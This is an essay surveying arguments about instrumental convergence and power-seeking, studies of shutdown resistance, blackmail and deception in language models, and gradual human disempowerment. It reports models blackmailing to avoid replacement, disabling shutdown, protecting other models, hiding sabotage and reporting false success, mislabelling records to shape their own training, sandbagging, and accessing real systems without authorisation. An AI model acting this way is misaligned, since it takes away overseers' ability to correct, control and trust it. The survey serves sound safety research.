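Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate aims are useful for many different final goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. None of these is useful in every case. A program with many copies may not need to protect any one of them, and an agent with good advisers may not need to be more intelligent. But even a modest goal can lead a machine to keep using resources. A machine with the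 goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on using resources to check its count, if nothing in its goals counted against doing so.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves its programmers defined. This is true of Deep Blue, but Omohundro's robot can represent its own off switch and the people near it. Today's AI agents are more like his robot than like Deep Blue.

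### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for fearing superintelligence relies on two different ideas of intelligence. The claim that machines would escape our control depends on general intelligence, the broad ability that put humans in charge of other animals. The claim that such machines might have absurd or terrible goals depends on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. But general intelligence, as we know it in people, includes the ability to question whether our goals are worth having. A machine would need that ability to have the kind of intelligence that put us in charge, but it might then give up an absurd goal such as counting grains of sand. Müller and Cannon conclude that the two premises do not fit together, although they agree that a purely instrumental AI could do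 serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

Müller and Cannon are right that we can't assume a very narrow kind of cleverness will conquer the world. But a machine might be good at finding means in every field, including science, war and persuasion, and this could be enough to defeat us even if it never questioned its goals. Thinking about a goal also doesn't always lead someone to drop it. An intelligent fraudster may understand every objection to fraud and carry on. To reject a goal, an agent needs some other value that counts against it, and we can't tell from a machine's ability to reflect which other values it would have. Müller and Cannon do establish that people who predict both superhuman ability and foolish goals need to explain why a machine that somebody actually built would have both.

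Conscious Entities argues that computing speed, inventiveness and agency are separate, so people could have fast and inventive machines that had no aims of their own. On this view, if machines with aims rebelled, they would have no natural advantage, because their opponents could use equally good tools. This is a reason to keep building tools that are not agents. Such tools would help less if companies preferred agents because they need less supervision, or if the rebels attacked before anyone knew about the rebellion.

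### The coffee-fetching robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated Omohundro's argument in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* with an imagined robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

Russell defended the example of a coffee-fetching robot in 2019 against Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who had just published an article on why nobody should fear the Terminator. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a tiny mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however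 small the chance that the person will interfere. Russell stressed that he had put no hatred, emotion or survival instinct into the model.

Zador replied that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan in the real world, because people would retaliate or send other robots to stop it. His reply doesn't affect Russell's claim about the model. The model still shows that a robot can have a reason to kill without being hostile, but it doesn't show how often robots would have that reason, since real robots will seldom come across a button that removes people without consequences.

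LeCun also pointed out that a robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. A machine's reason to keep running therefore depends largely on whether its goal persists. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has almost no future to protect, whereas a machine with the goal of keeping a company profitable always has more to do. A lasting goal isn't enough to make a machine dangerous, since a thermostat may keep its goal for thirty years. The danger comes from combining a lasting goal with the ability to plan and to act on the world, none of which is unique to people.

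LeCun also asked why anyone would build such a robot without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Russell answered that designers choose bad objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, which Russell took as proof that a system used by billions of people had been given the wrong goal, and LeCun as proof that people can correct their mistakes. Both were right about Facebook, but people can correct a machine only while it does not prevent them. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

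Russell's own remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among them, analysed when a robot would leave its off switch alone. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 4. If it lets the owner decide, and she makes the right choice nine times in ten, the expected value is 6:

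0.7 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × (−10) = 6

So the robot does better with a working off switch. But if it were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would expect 10 from going ahead and only 9 from waiting for a fallible owner, so it would have a reason to disable the switch. The remedy therefore works only if the robot stays unsure, and unsure about the right thing. A robot that wrongly became certain would resist being switched off as much as the one that fetches coffee.

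### How many goals favour staying on

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the 2019 debate had asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given what we believe about the agent's goals and surroundings. Turner has tried to turn such arguments into mathematics.

Suppose a robot can either shut down or keep running, and if it keeps running it can paint the house, dig the garden or clean the car. We don't know what the robot values, so we give each of the four outcomes a value at random. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot prefers to keep running three times in four. If staying on leaves n outcomes open, the share is n/(n + 1), so with 99 outcomes the robot would prefer to stay on 99 times in 100.

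The result doesn't require the values to be drawn independently. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use this kind of rearrangement to prove general theorems. Their agents move between a limited number of states, each of which has a reward. When the lasting outcomes reachable through one choice include a copy of those reachable through another, plus some extra ones, most ways of assigning rewards favour the larger set.

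They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In the small case, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random values. In their Pac-Man example, the game ends if a ghost catches the player, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions it is therefore best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them have nothing to do with Pac-Man's score.

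The claim that agents tend to seek power sometimes fails, so it is not true merely by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work by Turner, describes an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions. Similarly, a law degree may keep more careers open than an apprenticeship in a bakery, but the apprenticeship is the better choice for someone who wants to bake.

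### What the theorems leave out

Turner and his colleagues say their theorems cover only agents that follow the best possible policy in a finite world. Real systems learn imperfect policies and see only part of their surroundings. The researchers expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it. They also say they have no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others, so showing that an agent tends to stay alive in Pac-Man does not show that it would disempower humanity.

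Counting possible goals is also a doubtful way to predict which goals a machine will have. Most random strings of instructions make useless programs, yet programmers regularly write useful ones because they don't choose instructions at random. Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random either. If they made a robot that valued being off whenever its owner wanted it off, it wouldn't matter that most other possible robots would resist. The theorems are more relevant to what could happen when developers fail, but even then the goals would probably be close to the intended ones rather than random.

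The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the power-seeking theorems do not show what their supporters want them to, and do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the theorems have important gaps. They assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, which is only one kind of goal, and make detailed assumptions about the choices it faces. One theorem, for instance, divides the world into regions and sets rules for how resources in each region produce more resources. Such results can't establish Bostrom's claim that power is useful across a wide range of goals and situations.

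In a 2024 article on what he calls instrumental divergence, J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and making choices that gave it more choices later. He didn't find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He also pointed out that it is easy to define power in a way that guarantees it is useful. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, everyone has a reason to want it, but this doesn't help us predict what anyone will do.

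A bias towards an action may also leave that action very unlikely. Suppose a machine has a thousand possible plans, one of which is to take over the world, and is biased so that it is ten times as likely to choose this plan as any other. The chance that it tries to take over is still only about 1 per cent, so a takeover would not be the default outcome. The risk would still be worrying if companies ran millions of such machines, because tens of thousands of them could be expected to try.

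*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the inference that an agent will do whatever would help it achieve its goals. Bostrom's thesis concerns what would make a goal more likely to succeed. The argument for catastrophe also requires that agents will pursue power even if it means disempowering humanity, but agents with several goals don't usually sacrifice all the others for one. Most people would find a million pounds useful, for example, but very few would kill a neighbour to get it.

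This is the best of the objections, because it explains why intelligent people are not all like Omohundro's chess robot. But people refrain from murder because they have other goals that count against it, or because they fear punishment. A robot whose only goal was to get coffee would have nothing to weigh against that goal. The objection works if machines have enough of the right goals, which depends on how people train them.

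### When the tendency holds

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, and tries to state it without assumptions about rewards over time. He describes an agent's options by the outcomes it could bring about and how likely it could make each one. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. If the extra power extends its options in every direction, as money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get that power.

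An agent that survives loses no options and usually gains many, because it could still do nothing, which would have much the same result as being destroyed. Tarsney admits that this idealises a little. In practice, a robot that survives by fighting its owner loses the outcomes in which she trusts it.

That example shows the main limit of his result. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives more power in his sense. Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can settle all such cases. We have to know the agent's goals to predict what it will do.

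The tendency is more predictive for an agent that has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent would give up very little to gain the power to bring about almost any outcome, so the trade-offs that make ordinary choices hard to predict would mostly disappear. If this is right, the argument applies weakly to most AI systems in use today, which have little chance of taking over and a lot to lose by trying, but much more strongly to a machine that could succeed. Good behaviour by weak machines would then be poor evidence that strong ones would behave well, even if the weak ones had no plan to deceive anyone.

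### Two mistakes about how machines behave

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but they reject some popular reasons for thinking so. One is that AI systems will resent working without pay and take revenge. This assumes that a clever machine must have the emotions a person would have in its place, an assumption they call anthropomorphism.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast anthropomorphism with the opposite mistake, mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a mere machine. One example is the story in which an AI blindly carries out an instruction until it destroys humanity, never realising that people wanted something else. They think an AI clever enough to do this would know what its operators meant, and they worry that it would not care. They find both mistakes in *The Matrix*, where the machines are cold and logical yet feel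 disgust at human emotion.

They are right that neither picture of a machine can replace evidence about how it works, but their own expectation that AI will be indifferent to us needs such evidence too. Deep Blue's lack of human feeling is not evidence of indifference in a language model, which developers train on vast amounts of human writing and then train again to be helpful. If such a model seems kind or jealous, its training may explain why. The likeness does not prove that the model feels anything, or that it would behave like a person in a new situation, but it would be a mistake to rule out human-like behaviour in advance.

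### Whether sympathy would help and ambition would hurt

Omohundro's chess robot is frightening mainly because it lacks certain human traits. Most of us want many things besides winning at chess, and we care to some extent about the people in our way. A machine that cared about people for their own sake would count a death against a plan even if nobody could punish it. It would not need to feel sympathy, as long as its concern for people affected its choices.

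A machine that values human lives for their own sake is safer than one that cooperates only to achieve another goal. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible, and which behaves well because this helps it do so. If it found that it could calculate more decimals by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. A machine that also valued human lives would at least have a reason to hesitate.

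Human sympathy has faults that we would not want in a powerful machine. We often care more about one child we have seen in a photograph than about thousands we have not seen. Con artists exploit sympathy, and kind people sometimes lie to spare someone's feelings or interfere with others for their own good. A machine that cared deeply about our safety might stop us from climbing mountains. It might also sympathise with other machines and protect them from us. Bostrom's point about preserving goals applies here too, because a machine with a slightly mistaken idea of our welfare would see a reason to stop us from correcting it. So besides sympathy, it would need something like humility, which is roughly what Russell wants to provide through uncertainty.

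Ambition and the fear of death would probably make a machine more dangerous. The coffee robot protects itself only until it has delivered the coffee, and it would let itself be destroyed if that got the coffee there sooner. A machine that feared death would keep protecting itself after its task was done, and one that wanted to be in charge would have no natural stopping point. Ambitious people have usually been limited by their need for helpers, who could refuse, and by their own deaths. A machine that could copy itself might escape both limits.

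A machine does not need human-like traits to be dangerous, but some of those traits would change how dangerous it was. Developers can't easily give a language model human sympathy without human ambition, because the writing they use to train it is full of both.

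## What self-preserving and deceptive behaviour in current models shows

Language models have threatened people to avoid replacement, interfered with their own shutdown and misled the people they were working for. Most of this happened in simulated tests. The models have no evolutionary history that could have given them a fear of death, but developers train them on human writing, in which people usually want to live and fictional computers often do too. There are three main explanations for what looks like self-preservation:

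1. Imitation: the model does what a person, or an AI in a story, would do in its place. If so, its behaviour should depend on what it has read and on how much the situation resembles a story. It might resist shutdown even when staying on would not help with any task.
2. Training that rewards finishing tasks: the model resists because shutdown would leave its work undone, as instrumental convergence predicts. It should stop resisting once the work is finished or another system can take over, and resist more when its instructions stress the goal.
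3. Misreading: the model gets wrong which instruction takes priority, or treats the situation as a puzzle that testers have set. Its behaviour should change when the instructions are clear or when the test looks more real.

More than one of these can be true. For example, training that pushes a model hard towards finishing tasks may lead it to treat "finish the task" as the instruction that matters most.

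### Characters learned from text

A language model first learns to predict text. Representing what a character in a novel wants and believes helps it predict what the character will do next. Developers then train the model to write the lines of one character, a helpful AI assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already write.

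Some of their examples are odd. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about not revealing its "secret goal", the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Since the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret, this doesn't show that Claude had one, only that it drew on such writing to continue the text. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

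The theory also explains a more worrying result, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it to be insecure. Someone who slips flaws into a program is probably malicious, unless they were asked to do it and are only following instructions.

But the theory is hard to test, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour, while bizarre mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, can be dismissed as the model playing its character badly. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the character accounts for all of a model's aims. If it does, dangerous traits should be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. If something outside the character has its own aims, we can infer little about them from how pleasant the character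 is.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by having them handle email at a fictional company. Each model read that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of tests, according to *The Jerusalem Post*.

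The researchers then varied the model's reasons for blackmail. In the main version, the model faced replacement and the company was abandoning the goal it had given the model. When neither was true, no model blackmailed anyone. When the company kept the goal and the replacement would pursue it too, many models blackmailed less often, but blackmail did not disappear. A model that cared only about its task would have no reason to stop a successor that would do the same work. Unless the models overlooked that the successor shared their goal, training to finish tasks can't fully explain the blackmail.

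In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model had recognised the test and was playing along. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else may have caused the difference. A model that was continuing a story might also say the situation was real, because a character in the story would believe it was.

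In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. That training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. When the model had to act on its own, with email and other tools, it fell back on what other training text suggested an AI would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

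The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on stories alone also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is the best evidence that models imitate the AIs described in their training material, because the researchers changed that material but not the test. It doesn't prove that stories about bad AIs caused the blackmail, since stories about well-behaved AIs might reduce it whatever the cause.

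Simply showing the model good behaviour worked less well. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models have had perfect scores on the blackmail test since Claude Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike them. Anthropic did not train the later models on such scenarios, so their scores are more informative, though the test was public by then and their training data may have included descriptions of it.

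### Emotion-like states

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something like emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. To find the pattern for desperation, for example, they averaged the model's internal activity over the desperation stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and cleaned the result further. They could then measure this pattern in new situations, or strengthen it artificially to see what changed.

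Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs of the blackmail test. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" also raised the rate, as if the model had lost some hesitation. Moderate anger led to more blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

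These effects are strikingly human-like, though the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. The "desperate" pattern also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, where nobody was threatening to switch it off, so the effects are not a specific urge to survive. The patterns are also short-lived. They track whichever emotion matters to the passage that the model is reading or writing, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in its activity, although the model can look back at earlier text. The model's tone does not reliably reveal these patterns, since it sometimes cheated in calm, methodical prose when the "desperate" pattern was strengthened.

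### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested what models do when a shutdown interrupts their work. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that moving on to the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and carried on working.

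Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reanalyses this test. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

A strong urge to survive would probably not disappear just because the instruction was worded more clearly. But the result doesn't separate misreading from a push to finish tasks, because clearer wording both corrects any misunderstanding and makes shutting down part of doing the task well. The original instruction was also fairly clear. A person told to finish a job, but to let someone else interrupt it, would not normally block the interruption.

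Clearer wording also failed with some models. Palisade told them to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to put this above every other instruction. Most resisted less, but Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. The small rise may mean little, but misunderstanding can hardly explain a rate that high. Palisade has also reported that models resisted more when told they would never run again. This fits imitation as an explanation, but the models could also have been trying to complete their task, since they could not return to it if they never ran again.

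*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that some future systems will do so even when the result is an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim but are weak evidence for the second. The paper suggests that most results for twelve of the thirteen models may count against widespread resistance.

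Self-preserving and deceptive behaviour is more common when a model's instructions stress a goal. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes falsified measurements for auditors, or deliberately did badly on a test to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. It deceived less often than an earlier model, o3, and the rate depended strongly on the goals in its instructions. According to Fortune (2026), another Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing without language stressing a goal, and that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. The language therefore explains much of the behaviour in these tests, and its rarity in ordinary prompts is reassuring about how companies use models now.

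### Protecting other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found models protecting *other* models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of friendly interaction with. Dawn Song, who worked on the study, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of any goal.

The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, as people protect their families and sometimes strangers. A second Fortune (2026) article quotes them as saying there may be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Imitation is the best explanation here, since saving another model gives a model no extra time for its own work. Repeating the test with an old payroll program in place of the other model would be useful, because if models protected that too, they might simply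 be avoiding anything that looks hard to undo.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models into another invented situation. A laboratory planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the AI agent running the experiment had objected that this would stop the model from withdrawing consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader questioned it directly. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly.

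Gemini was sabotaging its assigned task, so a push to finish that task can't explain what it did. It behaved more like an employee who has lost an argument and goes behind the manager's back. It might have been playing a part because it thought it was being tested, a possibility it mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs. But it hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a small difference given so few runs. Lynch and his co-authors had also searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often models do this in ordinary use.

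### Protecting values from training

In a 2026 experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no. The experiment used two versions of the prompt, which differed in one sentence. When told that developers would use records labelled "non-compliant" to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 67 of 90 cases. When told that the "compliant" label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label in only 3 of 90.

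The records and the question stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The consequence was an explicit motive in some of the reasoning, and in one case Opus 4.8 described the correct label as "training future versions of me". The question's loose wording made the wrong label somewhat easier to justify. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 chose the right label 92 per cent of the time. With the original wording and an option to decline, it still gave the wrong label in about one case in six. GPT-5.5 was wrong in only 11 per cent of cases in the original version, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers had picked records about values that matter to Claude models.

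Opus 4.8 was protecting goals, often those of other models, rather than trying to stay switched on. This is closer to what Bostrom expected, although he expected machines to protect their own goals. The goals Opus 4.8 protected, such as opposing surveillance, are human-like in that many people hold them, and a model could have learned them from human writing or from Anthropic's training.

Models can also reason about training without being prompted to. Højmark and Newman noticed this at Apollo while reading records of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). In tests that made no reference to training, the model occasionally considered that training might reinforce whatever it did next and so make similar actions more likely in later models. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers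 wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this grew out of earlier reasoning about how to earn rewards that became more elaborate during reinforcement learning. If they are right, GLM-5.3 was neither copying a person nor trying to finish the task in front of it. OpenAI notes that a model reasoning this way may recognise a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction. It could then fail the test without having any dangerous aim.

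### Actions on real computer systems

Some unintended behaviour has affected people outside the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. These false instructions clearly explain part of the behaviour, because they led the models to misread their situation. A search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious. The search can't show how often models behave this way when they can reach the internet, because in most of those records they had no chance to do so.

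The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model tried to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). False instructions about internet access do not explain this behaviour.

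In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, less serious cases, some of them on US government agency websites. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in others it accessed restricted data. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

None of the kinds of action in the October report involves trying to stay switched on. The obvious reading is that Claude was trying to get something done and gave too little weight to whether it was allowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the security incidents, blaming motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, as well as the company's own poor security practices. Motivated reasoning is a common human failing, but a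 model could also learn it from training that rewards results, without copying humans.

A case that occurred outside any test is harder to classify. Lynch and his co-authors mention an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which offered a change to a software library. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The attack looks like the many posts on the internet written out of wounded pride, which a model could imitate, but it also served the agent's goal of getting its change accepted. We can't tell from one incident whether imitation, the goal or both led to the attack.

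### How to tell the explanations apart

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to use one scenario and vary its parts independently:

- whether the task is finished;
- whether the instructions clearly give shutdown priority;
- whether the shutdown affects the model itself, another model or an ordinary program;
- whether the AI has its usual name or a different one;
- whether there are signs that the situation is a test.

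If the model stopped resisting once the task was finished, however dramatic the story, this would support the explanation that its resistance comes from task training. If it kept resisting, but how much it resisted depended on the AI's name, imitation would be more likely. If it stopped only when the instructions were clear, it had probably misread the earlier ones, but the researchers would have to check that the new wording had not given it a new goal.

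The third item on the list has three settings and the others have two, which makes 48 combinations. Lynch and his co-authors ran each of their agent scenarios 20 times per model, which is too few to find rare behaviour. Something a model does 5 per cent of the time would not appear in 20 runs about 36 per cent of the time. Running each combination 300 times would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, something that happens once in a hundred runs. The whole experiment would then take 14,400 runs per model, far fewer than Palisade's total for thirteen models.

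Changing the prompt can't show where a tendency came from, so researchers would also have to vary the training. They could train copies of one model with and without stories about AIs that fight for survival, and give some copies of each kind much more practice at finishing tasks. Kutasov and his co-authors have done something like the first part by adding stories in which AIs behave well. For the second, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If more practice at finishing tasks increased resistance to shutdown in both kinds of copy, better stories would not be enough to remove it.

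## How people could lose influence without any hostile machine

Ordinary people have influence partly because more powerful people need their work. A government that mistreats its soldiers risks a mutiny, and a factory owner who cuts wages too far risks a strike. If machines took over all of that work, people would lose this influence even if every machine obeyed its owner.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, largely because none of them can run without people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, and without trying, by being the workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers the systems depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without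 it.

### How a loss of influence could spread

People in a rich city can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to supply it and customers earn wages to buy it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, so what people want largely determines what firms produce. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would stop reaching most households, and they would have less influence over what firms produce. This could happen without any manager intending it, because firms that keep slower human staff lose business to those that don't, and employers pay payroll taxes on people but not on software. Students would also have less reason to spend years learning a trade that machines are about to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would make employers more dependent on machines.

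In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off, perhaps on state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is richer than ever.

The argument about culture is less obvious. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, some because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, a very harmful idea has tended to limit its own spread, because it needs living people to hold it. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and now have a handful of members. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep a harmful idea in circulation whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a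 moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same character.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the self-reinforcing loss of human influence starts in culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as evidence that AI has already shifted elections. That evidence is mixed. When researchers altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of Americans for three months around the 2020 election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed. But three months is a short time, and those algorithms only ranked posts, while today's AI can also write them.

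Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers can also refuse orders that a fully obedient machine would carry out. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

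The closest thing to a test of this argument is the rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for fairly generous public services. But both are monarchies in which citizens have little say, so they show that people can live comfortably on a state's income without controlling it. Norway also has a lot of oil but is still a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found oil in 1969. Norway's example supports the paper's advice to tax AI before governments stop depending on workers.

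Losing influence in one area can weaken people in the others. Suppose haulage firms replace their drivers with software. The drivers can no longer stop deliveries by striking, so ministers have less reason to listen to their union. The government taxes the firms and pays the drivers an allowance to replace their wages, so the drivers now depend on ministers who no longer need them. The firms, now a major source of tax, press for looser rules and pay for advertising that presents automation as progress. If voters come to agree, the next industry can automate with less opposition.

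Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence shrinking usually organise and resist, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide into disaster without serious opposition. He expects that fear of a technological singularity could cause a "social singularity", a sudden break in society, before any machine reached that point. In one sign of such a reaction, Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped swing the American midterm elections in November. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. But it works best while people can still withhold something others need, so a backlash in 2026 is stronger evidence about the next few years than about a time when nobody needs human work.

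### Whether people keep the skills they hand over

People can take work back from machines only if they still know how to do it. Butler worried that machinery would weaken the body, and McLuhan worried that people go numb to the faculties they extend. Recent studies test the narrower claim that people do a task worse on their own after AI has helped them with it.

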